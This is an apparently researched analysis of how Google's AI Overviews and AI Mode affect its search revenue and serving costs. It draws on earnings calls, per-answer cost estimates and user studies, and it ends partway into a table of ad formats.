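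The gap in earnings can also shrink as Google shows ads to more AI Mode users. Google had opened AI Mode to users in most of the world by the end of 2025, but had tested ads in it only in the United States before the expansion of October 2026, according to The Register. If half of AI Mode queries came from places without ads and the other half earned 80% of what a traditional query does, the average would be 40%, the figure in the example. Most of the shortfall would then come from Google's decision to add advertising slowly. Schindler said that experiments with ads had given encouraging results.

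Forrester is right that the AI Mode effect won't go away on its own, but Google has more control over it than over exchange rates. It can show more ads in AI Mode, at the risk of annoying users, or send fewer commercial searches there.

### The comparison with mobile

Pichai responded to concerns about revenue by comparing the change to the move to mobile more than a decade ago. He said Google was again concentrating first on making search good for users, and monetization would follow. In the move to mobile, advertisers at first paid less for clicks on phones because people bought less on small screens.

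Google's results from those years support him on revenue. In the third quarter of 2012, the average cost-per-click was about 15% lower than a year before, but paid clicks had increased by about 33%. Revenue from Google's own sites grew by about 20% a year, from $26.1 billion in 2011 to $45.1 billion in 2014. Phones lowered the average cost-per-click, but so did exchange rates and growth in poorer countries.

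The figures also show how revenue kept growing. In the last quarter of 2013, the price of a click was still falling, by about 11%, but Google made up for it by selling about 31% more clicks. In the 2026 results, prices are rising slowly, and paid clicks grew by only 8% in a quarter when queries supposedly grew faster than they had for five years. If AI Mode is creating huge numbers of new searches, they haven't yet led to a large increase in ad clicks.

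There is reason to expect AI Mode to affect revenue differently from the shift to phones. Phones let people search in the street or in a shop, where they might want to buy something immediately, and showed them a smaller version of the same page, with ads above the links. AI Mode changes the page itself and may give users less reason to click on anything. The shift to phones does show that Google can rebuild its advertising around a new product. In 2013 it changed its system so that advertisers bought clicks on phones and computers through the same campaigns.

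Pichai also chose a precedent that he knew had ended well. Google's voice assistant on smart speakers is a less favorable one. Like AI Mode, it gave people one answer instead of a list of links, and it never became a large advertising business.

### How far to trust what executives say

Executives can choose what to reveal on an earnings call, but US securities law lets investors sue over false statements of fact. The law gives more protection to forecasts that come with suitable warnings, and Alphabet's head of investor relations opened the October call with a routine warning of this kind. Schindler's remark that AI Mode was earning less deserves more weight than his assurance that the rate will improve, because it described something that had already happened.

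The remark also hurt Alphabet's shares, so he probably didn't exaggerate the problem. But he had to explain disappointing revenue, and other explanations could have sounded worse. Investors have worried for years that people will leave Google for other companies' chatbots. They would be much less worried to hear that a new Google product is popular but doesn't have many ads yet, and the claim about record query growth fits that explanation well. The explanation may be true, but the call doesn't provide the numbers needed to check it.

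Google has those numbers, or could easily get them. It often changes Search for a small group of users and compares them with everyone else. Two days after the October call, one user reported that the AI Mode button had disappeared from his browser. Rijo quotes the search journalist Barry Schwartz, who explained that Google runs such tests to collect data. Nobody else has confirmed that particular test. But if Google hid AI Mode from a random group for long enough, the difference in advertising revenue per person would reflect both the searches that AI Mode replaces and the ones it adds. The comparison also wouldn't depend on what counts as a query. Alphabet has published no such result, and it has business reasons to keep even a good one private, since rivals and advertisers would also learn from it.

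## What engineering estimates say an AI answer costs

Alphabet has announced percentage cuts in the cost of its AI answers, but not the cost itself. Outsiders can estimate it from the list prices Google charges other companies for its models, or from the energy and chips that one answer uses. For an answer from a small model, the first method gives about 1 cent and the second about a fiftieth of a cent, compared with the 4 to 5 cents that the average search earns.

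### How AI Mode produces an answer

Suppose a user asks AI Mode which running shoes suit flat feet, grip well on wet trails and cost less than $120. A model splits the question into several narrower searches, perhaps one on shoes for flat feet, one on grip and one on prices. Google calls this "query fan-out". Google's search system runs each search much as if the user had typed it and picks out useful passages from the pages it finds.

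Google then gives the model those passages, the question and some standing instructions. The model processes all this text and generates the answer one token at a time. Many models first generate "reasoning" tokens, rough working that users mostly don't see.

A traditional search involves one query and no written answer, so AI Mode adds the cost of running extra queries, processing the retrieved text and generating the reply. An AI Overview probably adds less, because it is shorter and can use results Google has already found for the page.

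Output costs more per token than input because a model can process thousands of input tokens in parallel but has to finish each output token before starting the next. For most current Gemini models, Google charges five to eight times as much per token for output as for input.

The extra words in AI Mode's longer questions cost almost nothing. Ten more words are about 13 tokens, which cost less than a thousandth of a cent at a small model's price. Nearly one in six AI Mode queries used voice or images by the end of 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), but these also add little. In its price list for live conversations, Google counts a photo as 258 tokens and a second of speech as 25. Longer questions cost more mainly because they tend to need more searches, more source material and a longer answer.

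Follow-up questions can be expensive because the model takes the earlier conversation as input. Suppose each question brings in 8,000 tokens of new text and produces a 1,000-token answer. If the system keeps everything, the fourth question requires 35,000 input tokens and the whole conversation requires 86,000, compared with 32,000 for four unrelated questions. Google can avoid most of this growth by dropping the old web pages and keeping only the questions and answers.

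### The estimates of 2023

The idea that AI answers would be ruinously expensive dates from the months after ChatGPT was released. In February 2023 Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard search. He also expected the cost to fall quickly.

Reuters also reported Morgan Stanley's estimate that Google handled 3.3 trillion searches in 2022 at about 0.2 cents each. The bank calculated that if AI answered half of them in 50 words, Google's costs would rise by $6 billion a year by 2024. That is about 0.36 cents extra per AI answer, which would make such a search nearly three times as expensive as a traditional one, rather than ten times.

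SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that running the version of ChatGPT available at the time on every Google search would cut Alphabet's operating income by $36 billion a year. It assumed about 10 trillion searches a year, twice as many as Google later reported. Reuters cited another SemiAnalysis estimate, $3 billion, which allowed for Google's own chips and other savings. The estimates differ because SemiAnalysis assumed in the second that Google would run the model more efficiently, and how efficiently Google can do so is still the main uncertainty.

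### A cost from list prices

The cost of one answer is:

Cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + retrieval

The example below assumes 8,000 input tokens, or a few paragraphs from each of about twenty web pages, and 1,000 output tokens, including reasoning. It also assumes three searches at a fifth of a cent each, which is Morgan Stanley's figure. The token prices come from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* for December 2026.

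| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Input | Output | Retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (small) | $0.30 / $2.50 | 0.24¢ | 0.25¢ | 0.60¢ | 1.1¢ |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (medium) | $0.75 / $3.75 | 0.60¢ | 0.38¢ | 0.60¢ | 1.6¢ |
| Gemini 4 Argon (large) | $4.00 / $20.00 | 3.20¢ | 2.00¢ | 0.60¢ | 5.8¢ |

The answer costs between five and 29 times as much as a traditional search costing a fifth of a cent. Hennessy's tenfold estimate is still within that range, although today's answers are much longer than the 50 words Morgan Stanley assumed.

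Most AI Mode users don't get the largest model. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google offers Gemini 4 Argon to consumers only on its paid plans, in both AI Mode and the Gemini app. The first two rows are therefore a better guide to the cost of a free answer.

The retrieval estimate is the least reliable number in the table. Google charges outside companies $14 per 1,000 searches, or 1.4 cents each, when a model looks something up in Google's index. A single request can trigger several searches, according to Google's price list for developers. Three would cost 4.2 cents, though the customer wouldn't pay extra for the input tokens the searches supplied.

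But 1.4 cents can't be close to what a search costs Google. In March 2025 the company said it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, which would cost $70 billion at that price. Alphabet's cost of revenues, excluding traffic acquisition costs, was $26 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or $104 billion a year at that rate, and this includes YouTube's payments for content and the cost of running Google Cloud. Search can hardly account for two-thirds of it. A fifth of a cent is more plausible, and may be too high for the extra searches, since they don't need a results page or their own ad auction.

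Google's token prices probably exceed its costs too. It halves the price of most of these models for customers who can wait for their results, and presumably still doesn't lose money. Answers in AI Mode are more expensive to serve than those delayed jobs, because users need them immediately and Google must have enough chips for the busiest hours. Prices also depend on demand and on the quality of the model. For example, the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on 1 January 2027 because an introductory offer ends, without a matching jump in the cost of running it.

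For comparison with these costs, annualized Search and other revenue of about $253 billion works out to 5.1 cents per search, assuming 5 trillion searches a year. The real average is lower because the number of searches has grown since March 2025 and the revenue includes some advertising outside Search. With 6 trillion searches, the same revenue would be 4.2 cents per search.

An answer from the small model would therefore cost about a quarter of what the average search earns, and one from the large model would cost more than the search earns. But few searches earn close to the average. A question about the height of a mountain earned nothing before AI, so an AI answer increases the loss from a fifth of a cent to about a cent. A hotel search that leads to a paid click may earn a dollar or more, so the cost of the answer hardly matters. Google's added costs from AI depend heavily on how many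 unprofitable questions it answers this way.

### A cost from energy and chips

In August 2025 Cooper Elsworth and colleagues at Google published *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, which estimated the energy used by a text prompt in the Gemini app. They measured the energy used by active AI chips and added the energy used by supporting processors and memory, idle machines kept in reserve, and data-centre overheads such as cooling. The median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips accounted for 58% of that energy.

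At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 0.0024 cents. Electricity for five trillion such prompts a year would cost $120 million, less than a twentieth of one percent of Search and other revenue. Electricity supply can still limit how many data centres Google builds, because new power plants and grid connections take years.

The chips cost more than the electricity. The AI chips' share of the energy, about 0.14 watt-hours, would run a 500-watt chip for one second. If that chip costs $15,000 including its share of the server, lasts six years and is busy half the time, one second of useful work costs about 0.016 cents, six or seven times as much as the electricity for the whole prompt. The chip and electricity together cost roughly 0.02 cents per prompt. The chip's price and power are illustrative, but even at three times the chip price, the total would be only about 0.05 cents.

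That is far less than the half a cent Google would charge for the tokens in the small-model example. Part of the gap is probably profit and the cost of developing models, which Google recovers through its prices. The prompts also differ, since someone who asks the Gemini app to reword a sentence doesn't need 8,000 tokens of web pages. A few very long prompts could also make the average Gemini prompt use much more energy than the median one. An AI Mode answer therefore probably costs more than 0.02 cents, but an AI Overview may cost about that much.

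### The yearly bill

The table below multiplies these costs by the number of AI answers in a year, assuming 5 trillion searches. It subtracts a fifth of a cent from the list-price estimates, because Google would have paid for a traditional search anyway. The energy-and-chips estimate includes no additional searches.

| Basis | Extra cost per answer | 20% of searches get an AI answer | 60% of searches get an AI answer |
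|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and chips | 0.02¢ | $0.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| List price, small model | 0.9¢ | $9 billion | $27 billion |
| List price, medium model | 1.4¢ | $14 billion | $41 billion |
| List price, large model | 5.6¢ | $56 billion | $168 billion |

Alphabet's estimated bill varies threefold with the share of searches that get an AI answer and nearly 300-fold with the cost per answer. Outside counts of how often AI Overviews appear therefore can't narrow the range much.

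Alphabet's accounts rule out the highest estimates. Alphabet reported that its cost of revenues, excluding traffic acquisition, rose 15% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, an increase of about $3.4 billion a quarter, or $14 billion a year. That increase includes depreciation, YouTube content, pay and the costs of a fast-growing cloud business. Google opened AI Mode to the public during that year, so AI Mode probably added much less than $14 billion to annual costs. It could have added more only if Google saved money elsewhere, for example by making AI Overviews cheaper to run.

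The number of tokens Google processes sets another limit on the cost. In October 2025 Pichai said Google was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion a month across all its products, or 15.6 quadrillion a year. Outside customers using the models directly accounted for about 3.7 quadrillion of those. Search shared the rest with the Gemini app, Gmail and Google's other products. If Search had used all the remaining tokens, it could have produced about 1.3 trillion answers of the size in the example, which would have cost $6.5 billion at the small model's current price or $13 billion at the medium model's.

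Both limits suggest that AI answers cost Google less than $14 billion a year around the start of 2026, and probably only a few billion. A cost of $14 billion would be about 5.5% of "Search and other" revenue. Usage has grown since then, so the limit is probably higher now.

None of these figures includes the cost of developing the models. Alphabet's shared AI research cost $7.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 71% from a year earlier, according to Rijo. At that rate, it would cost about $31 billion a year, more than twice the highest serving bill that is plausible given the accounts. But Google would need to develop models for Cloud and the Gemini app even if Search had no AI answers, and the development cost doesn't rise when someone asks another question.

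Google could replace most of these assumptions with data from its own logs, such as the average number of tokens in an answer, the share of questions that go to each model and how busy its chips are. Without that data, nobody outside the company can tell whether a typical AI Mode answer costs a twentieth of a cent or a cent. Putting AI answers on every search would cost about $2.5 billion a year at the lower figure and $50 billion at the higher one, at which point Google would have to limit which searches get them.

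### How far costs have fallen

Google has announced large reductions in unit costs, though each announcement measures something slightly different.

| Announced | What became cheaper | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Machine cost of queries with AI Overviews | More than 90% in 18 months |
| February 2026 | Gemini serving unit costs | 78% over 2025 |
| April 2026 | "Core AI responses" in AI Overviews and AI Mode | More than 30% since the upgrade to Gemini 3 |
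| July 2026 | AI Mode responses | Lowest cost since launch, with no figure |

Pichai (2024) said that Google doubled the size of the model behind AI Overviews while making the first reduction, so the saving didn't come simply from switching to a smaller model. But Google started from an experimental product, and early versions of a system usually have the most waste to remove.

The widely quoted 78% fall in unit cost is the figure Pichai gave investors in February 2026. It covers Gemini as a whole, including the app and sales to businesses, and he didn't define the "unit". If he meant a token, the cost of an answer may have fallen much less. For example, an answer that uses three times as many tokens as before, each 78% cheaper, costs 34% less.

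April's reduction is more relevant to Search, but it is measured from the upgrade to Gemini 3, which reached AI Mode in late 2025 and AI Overviews in January 2026. If Gemini 3 was more expensive than the model it replaced, a 30% saving may only have returned costs to their earlier level. July's statement partly resolves this, because if AI Mode responses cost less than at any time since launch, even with the more advanced features Pichai mentioned, Google had more than offset any increase.

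The percentages can't properly be multiplied together, because they cover different products and overlapping periods. Multiplying them anyway would leave only about 1.5% of the original cost, reducing Hennessy's 2023 figure of roughly 2 cents per AI answer to 0.03 cents. That is close to the estimate from energy and chips. The agreement is weak evidence that list prices greatly overstate Google's costs.

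Elsworth and colleagues found that the median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier, mostly because of changes to the models. Some of the fall could be because the median prompt in 2025 was a simpler request than the one in 2024.

Google says the cost of serving a current model has fallen, but the price it charges customers to use one has risen. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite costs $1.50 per million output tokens, and its successor, 3.5 Flash-Lite, costs $2.50. Gemini 3 Flash costs $0.50 per million input tokens, and 3.5 Flash costs $1.50. The newer models may need more computing, but Google has also been short of capacity, which gives it little reason to pass on its savings.

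### Where the savings come from

Handling many users at once, or batching, avoids the most obvious waste. To produce each output token, a chip has to load the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) from memory. If they take up 50 gigabytes and the chip can load 5,000 gigabytes a second, each load takes a hundredth of a second, so one user gets 100 tokens a second. But the chip can use the same load to produce the next token for 100 users, giving nearly 10,000 tokens a second in total at little extra cost.

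Batch size is limited because each user's conversation also takes up memory, and waiting to fill a batch delays the answer. Google receives thousands of searches every second, so it can fill large batches without making anyone wait long.

Smaller models cost less per token. Google can train one to imitate a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation, and send only the hardest questions to the larger model. In the list-price example, sending 5% of questions to Argon instead of Flash-Lite would raise the average cost by about 22%. Google uses speculative decoding in AI Overviews. A small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once, which is faster than having the large model generate them one by one.

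Caching means storing work for reuse. If thousands of people ask how long to boil an egg, Google can generate the answer once and show it to all of them. People ask longer, more specific questions in AI Mode, and these repeat less often, so their answers are harder to reuse. Personalized answers are even harder to reuse.

A system can also store the model's intermediate calculations for text it has already processed and reuse them for follow-up questions. Google charges 5% to 10% of the normal input price for such text. In the four-question conversation above, this would reduce the input cost on Flash-Lite from 2.6 cents to 1.1 cents, before any storage charge.

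Google pays less for each calculation by using chips it designs itself, called TPUs. This avoids Nvidia's profit margin, although Google still pays other companies to help develop and manufacture the chips. The eighth generation includes TPU 8i, a version for serving models, which Alphabet said offers 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation. The same work should therefore cost about 44% less (1 − 1/1.8). Google gets that saving only on the new chips, and still has to pay off the old ones.

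Keeping chips busier also lowers costs, and Pichai listed better utilization among the reasons for the 78% reduction. If the $15,000 chip in the earlier example were busy three-quarters of the time rather than half, each answer would cost a third less. Google can fill quiet hours with jobs that don't need an immediate result, which is one reason to sell delayed processing at half price.

### Longer answers, reasoning and agents

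Lower unit costs reduce the total bill only if usage grows more slowly than costs fall. After a 78% reduction in unit cost, usage has to rise about 4.5-fold to return the bill to its original level. Outside customers increased the number of tokens they process through Google's models by that much in a year, from 7 billion a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Google hasn't published the equivalent figure for Search.

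Reasoning can multiply the length of a response without lengthening the visible answer, and Google charges its customers for reasoning tokens as output. An extra 5,000 tokens would add 1.25 cents to an answer from Flash-Lite, more than doubling its cost, and 10 cents to one from Argon. Extra searches also raise the cost. Deep Search, a feature in Google's AI Mode, can run hundreds of searches for one question, and 200 of them would cost 40 cents at Morgan Stanley's rate.

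Google already limits who can use its most expensive models. Rijo reports that Google restricted free Gemini app accounts to Flash-Lite from 9 October 2026 and gave no reason. Saving computing power and selling subscriptions are both obvious motives, so the change doesn't prove that the larger models were losing money.

Agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a table or comparing shops, could raise costs further. At each step, the model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes into the model's input for the next step. A 20-step task averaging 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per step would cost about 19 cents on Gemini 3.8 Flash at its introductory price. If the system could reuse 90% of the input from a cache, the cost would fall to about 7 cents, still more than the average search earns.

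Pichai said in October that Google was bringing more of these features to Search next and would again monetize them later. Google can afford 19 cents for an agent that completes a hotel booking if the hotel pays Google a few dollars for the customer. It would lose money if people mostly used the agent to check whether a restaurant was open.

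## What studies of users show about clicks and searches

An AI answer costs Google advertising revenue only if the user would otherwise have clicked on an ad. Researchers outside the company can't see its revenue, but they can record what volunteers do in their browsers. They have mostly measured clicks on ordinary links, which matter to publishers but earn Google nothing directly. Google sells ads on many publishers' sites, so it loses a little revenue when visits to them fall, but it doesn't count that revenue under "Search and other".

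### The Pew browsing study

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (July 2025). *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the analysis in more detail. The researchers recorded the browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025, including 68,879 distinct Google queries. In April they reran the searches to see which produced an AI Overview, so some pages may have differed from what people originally saw.

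About 18% of searches produced an Overview. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview about 1% of the time. They ended their browsing session 26% of the time after seeing a page with an Overview, compared with 16% after a page without one. The researchers didn't count clicks on ads separately.

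The raw comparison can mislead because Google doesn't add Overviews at random. Chapekis and colleagues found that they appeared more often on longer queries and on those beginning with a question word. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg may find the answer without clicking, while someone who types the name of a bank probably wants its website. Suppose people click on 8% of question searches and 16% of other searches, whatever Google shows them. If Overviews appeared only on questions, the click rate would be half as high on searches with an Overview, even though the Overviews had no effect.

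To reduce this problem, the researchers fitted a statistical model that accounts for each person's habits and the length and form of the query. The odds of a click were still about half as high when an Overview appeared, although the gap was smaller for longer queries. The model leaves out other factors, such as whether the person was about to buy something, and the researchers make no causal claim. Google said Pew's findings relied on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

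Selection also makes trends hard to interpret. Ahrefs, a company that sells search data, estimated in April 2025 that Overviews reduced clicks to the top-ranking page by 34.5%, and by February 2026 its estimate was 58%. Its competitor Semrush found a change in the other direction, according to AdExchanger. The share of searches with an Overview that ended without a click fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% that October. People may have become more willing to click, or Google may have started adding Overviews to the kinds of query where people click more, which could lower the share even if nobody's habits changed.

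### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, addressed selection bias with a randomized experiment. They recruited 1,065 US desktop users in January 2026 and paid them to keep a Chrome extension installed for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension deleted AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google's normal page, and the extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search.

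The extension recorded when Google would have shown an Overview, even when the extension hid it, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kinds of query with and without Overviews. Over 95% of the people who weren't sent to AI Mode noticed no change to Google or weren't sure whether it had changed.

The table covers only searches that triggered an Overview. The ad-click figures come from the April draft, and the others come from a June revision that PPC Land reported.

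| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on ordinary links per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no click on an ordinary link | 73% | 54% |
| Clicks on ads per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Agarwal and Sen wrote in a summary for ProMarket that Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary links by 39.8%. Both groups clicked about equally often on searches that didn't trigger an Overview, so it's unlikely that some other difference between the groups caused the result. Sen told Seufert in the interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that the researchers swapped the two groups after two weeks and again saw more clicks when the extension hid the Overviews.

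Nearly all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page. Hiding those increased clicks by 88%, while hiding ones lower down made no difference. This suggests that Google could give publishers back some of their traffic by moving the summaries down, although Google chooses where to put each Overview, so the queries that get one at the top may differ from the rest.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) addresses the selection problem differently, by comparing visits to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the corresponding articles in other languages, whose readers were presumably not seeing Overviews. This keeps the subject the same, but it can't separate the effect of Overviews from other changes that affected English readers more, such as ChatGPT's growth. The estimated loss of search traffic is about 5% in one version of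 the paper and about 15% in another. Both estimates include readers whose searches produced no Overview, so they should be well below Agarwal and Sen's 40%.

### Advertising clicks and commercial queries

The most important result for Alphabet is that people clicked on about two ads per 100 searches whether or not they saw an AI Overview. This is the most direct independent evidence that Overviews cost Google little advertising revenue, and it fits the company's statement that Overviews earn money at about the usual rate.

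The experiment was too small to show that Overviews don't reduce ad clicks, though. It included about 29,400 searches that triggered an Overview, split between the two groups. Even if every search were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.3 ad clicks per 100 searches, or 16% of the average. The true margin is wider because each person made many searches. Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that they could have missed smaller effects. Their registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, had been to recruit about 1,500 people.

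Even a 16% loss of ad clicks on searches that triggered an Overview would reduce all ad clicks by only about 4%. In the group that saw Google's normal page, Overviews appeared on 43% of searches, but those searches produced only about a quarter of the ad clicks. Searches that triggered an Overview produced two ad clicks per 100, compared with five or six for those that didn't.

The type of query explains much of this. In the June revision, 71% of searches were informational, and hiding the Overview on these added 0.26 ordinary clicks per search. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect on navigational searches, where the user wants a particular site, or on transactional ones, where the user wants to buy or do something. Only 12% of the searches in the sample were transactional, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on them. If someone looks up a medieval king and reads only the Overview,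 an encyclopedia loses a visitor, but this probably costs Google nothing.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found search ads on 2.16% of 7,583 results pages that had an Overview. Most of the queries were informational, and the share is probably higher in ordinary searching. Agarwal and Sen's participants clicked on about two ads per 100 searches that showed an Overview. If only 2.16% of those searches had shown ads, the participants would have clicked on nearly every ad they saw.

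The marketing agency Seer Interactive reported a much more alarming figure. Across 42 client organizations, the click-through rate on ads fell 68% between June 2024 and September 2025 for queries with AI Overviews. But that drop includes the effect of everything else that changed over those 15 months. The rate can also fall without any loss of clicks if Google shows the ads to more people who aren't interested in them.

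Seer's 68% figure is hard to reconcile with Alphabet's accounts if it describes the effect of Overviews on Google as a whole. Suppose searches with Overviews now produce a quarter of Google's paid clicks, and used to produce so many more that this is a 68% drop. Google would then have lost about a third of all its paid clicks, but Alphabet reported that paid clicks grew in both the second and third quarters of 2025.

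None of these studies measures ad clicks in AI Mode, the product that Google says earns less. Agarwal and Sen sent some people to AI Mode, but for that group they report only clicks on ordinary links, which fell to 0.36 per search from 0.53 on Google's normal page. They counted a whole conversation as one search, so the difference per question was probably larger. Many people in this group dropped out or found ways around AI Mode. Those who stayed rated their satisfaction with Google at 2.9 out of 5, compared with about 4 in the other groups. People who choose AI Mode presumably like it better than people who have to use it for everything.

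*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses browsing records from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. In those records, 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Some of that gap is because people use ChatGPT for tasks like writing, which don't require a website. But the gap persisted when the researchers compared sessions that took place during similar kinds of browsing. If people rarely leave a conversational interface to visit other websites, Google may find it hard to sell many ad clicks in one.

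### Does AI create searches?

Google says that most AI Mode queries don't replace traditional searches, and that total queries are growing at a record rate. The experiment tests a related claim, that AI Overviews make people search more. Over two weeks, people who saw Overviews averaged 98 searches, about five more than people whose Overviews were hidden.

Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews don't materially affect how often people search, but their data are too imprecise to show that. The margin of error was about 17 searches either way, so Overviews could have increased searches by more than a quarter or reduced them by about a tenth. Either change would matter a lot to Google.

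The evidence on AI Mode is even weaker. The 295 people sent to it started 12,507 conversations, or about 42 each, while people in the other groups made about 91 searches each. This difference doesn't show that AI Mode reduces searching, because many people left the AI Mode group early and one conversation can contain several questions. A proper test would offer AI Mode to some people and withhold it from others, since Google's claim is about people who choose to use it.

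### How many searches have chatbots taken?

In November 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, counting only requests for which ChatGPT searched the web. Shi and colleagues note that the news report of this claim gave no source for the Google figure.

The ratio of ChatGPT searches to Google searches depends heavily on what counts as a search. In *ChatGPT Has 12% of Google's Search Volume*, Stox compared ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts in July 2025 with Google's 13.7 billion daily searches, a ratio of 18%. He then counted 65% of ChatGPT's use as search, which reduced the ratio to 12%. Tech Digest reported that OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard classified 24% of ChatGPT conversations in July 2025 as information-seeking, up from 14% a year earlier. Applying that 24% to the same prompts would give a ratio of about 4%.

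People ask ChatGPT many things they would never have typed into a search engine, so these ratios don't show how many searches Google has lost. To estimate the loss, Shi and colleagues followed 1,008 households that started using ChatGPT regularly, and compared them with households that hadn't started yet. The new users had been making about 35 searches a week on Google, Bing and Yahoo. In the first four weeks they made about nine more a week than expected. By weeks 20 to 30 they were making about 14 fewer, a fall of 39%.

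ChatGPT may not have caused all of that fall, because households choose when to start using it. For example, someone looking for a job might use both ChatGPT and Google heavily for a month and then need neither. The early rise and later fall could explain why previous studies disagreed. According to Shi and colleagues, Padilla and others found that searches declined gradually after people adopted chatbots in 2022 and 2023, while *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found a short-lived increase.

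On 5 February 2025 OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Users didn't choose the date, so the change allowed a better test. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that were already using ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT. Use of ChatGPT rose, but there was no detectable overall change in conventional searches. The margin of error was about 3.7 searches a week either way, which is large compared with the 18.5 a week that the median ChatGPT household had been making.

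The households that had searched least did reduce their searches, by about 3.7 a week, or 36%, while heavier searchers showed no clear change. PPC Land reported that an earlier version of the paper found an overall fall of 9.4%, so these results may depend on the method.

Shi and colleagues also estimate that after the February change, visits from search engines fell by 46% for online tools and by 27% for brands' shopping sites. Both estimates are statistically weak and are smaller under another method. The shopping decline would matter more to Google, because companies advertise heavily on product searches.

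At its peak in these data, ChatGPT reached about 8% of households a month, while Google reached about 49%. If all the ChatGPT households also used Google, searched as much as other Google users and then cut their searches by 39%, Google would have lost about 6% of its searches by mid-2025. This rough estimate is probably too high for that date, because it treats everyone who tried ChatGPT as a regular user. It could easily be too low for late 2026, after another year of growth. The data also leave out phones.

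### The search business Google would have had without AI

The effect of AI search on Alphabet's revenue is the difference between what Search earns now and what it would earn now without AI features. Comparing 2026 with 2024 would wrongly include losses to ChatGPT and other chatbots, which would have kept improving and taken business from Google even if it had left its results page alone.

All the figures in the example below are invented. A traditional search earns 1 and an AI Mode query earns 0.4. By 2026, Google has lost 15 of its original 100 searches, some to AI Mode and some to chatbots, but has gained 20 AI Mode queries.

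| | Traditional searches | AI Mode queries | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2026, with AI Mode | 85 | 20 | 93 |
| 2026, without AI Mode, if few people leave | 97 | 0 | 97 |
| 2026, without AI Mode, if many people leave | 88 | 0 | 88 |

Compared with 2024, AI Mode seems to have cost Google 7. If few people would have switched to chatbots without AI Mode, it cost Google 4, and if many would have, it earned Google an extra 5. AI Mode breaks even if chatbots would otherwise have taken 7% of searches, or a smaller share if the people leaving took their hotel and insurance searches with them.

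Google treated ChatGPT as a serious threat. It declared a "Code Red" over ChatGPT three years before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared one over Gemini (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Seufert said people at Google had defended AI Overviews to him by asking what else they could have done when ChatGPT threatened their business. In February, *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Gemini was narrowing ChatGPT's lead in app and web use. Google can therefore compete for chatbot users, but the Gemini app still carried no ads that spring, and keeping users there didn't protect Search revenue.

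Agarwal and Sen's results count against this defence, at least for AI Overviews. People whose Overviews disappeared were as satisfied with Google as everyone else and found information just as easily, so it seems unlikely that many would have left over the missing feature. But two weeks is a short time to abandon a habit, and people might gradually come to prefer a chatbot if Google never offered them AI answers.

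The argument is more convincing for AI Mode, since people who want to ask long questions and follow-ups are the most likely to use ChatGPT instead. The studies of ChatGPT can't show how many people would have left Google if it had offered no AI answers, because Google showed AI Overviews throughout the period that Shi and colleagues examined. Their estimates describe the searches Google lost despite offering some AI answers. AI Mode's staggered launch might allow a better estimate. US users got it in May 2025, a few months before users in most other countries, so researchers could check whether ChatGPT's growth slowed in the United States first.

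## What trials of advertising in AI answers have shown

In the one comparison Google has published from its trials of ads in AI Mode, people clicked on sponsored products about as often as on unsponsored ones in the same list. Google didn't give the click rate, the share of answers that carry an ad or the price of a click. Academic experiments provide more detail about how people respond to ads in chatbots, but they used systems the researchers had built themselves.

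### Why a conversation has less room for ads

A traditional results page can show several ads above and below the links, and users can skip any that don't interest them. AI Mode writes a single answer, so an ad in the middle interrupts it, and an ad at the bottom reaches only people who read that far.

A poor ad can also do more harm in an AI answer than in a list of search results, where people expect to choose for themselves. Someone who asks AI Mode which shoes to buy expects it to have compared them. If it includes one pair because a shop paid, that person has reason to doubt the other recommendations too. Google could then lose their later searches, including the few that earn most of its money.

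Timing the ads is also harder. A user might start by asking how to train for a first trail race, then ask whether ordinary running shoes will do, and finally ask which trail shoes under $120 can arrive by Friday. The last question is worth far more to a shop than the first. An ad after the first question may seem irrelevant, but if Google waits, the user may leave before asking the last.

### Google's formats

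Google sells ads around its AI answers, inside them and, most recently, in replies to follow-up questions.

| Format | Where the ad appears | Availability |
|---|---|---|
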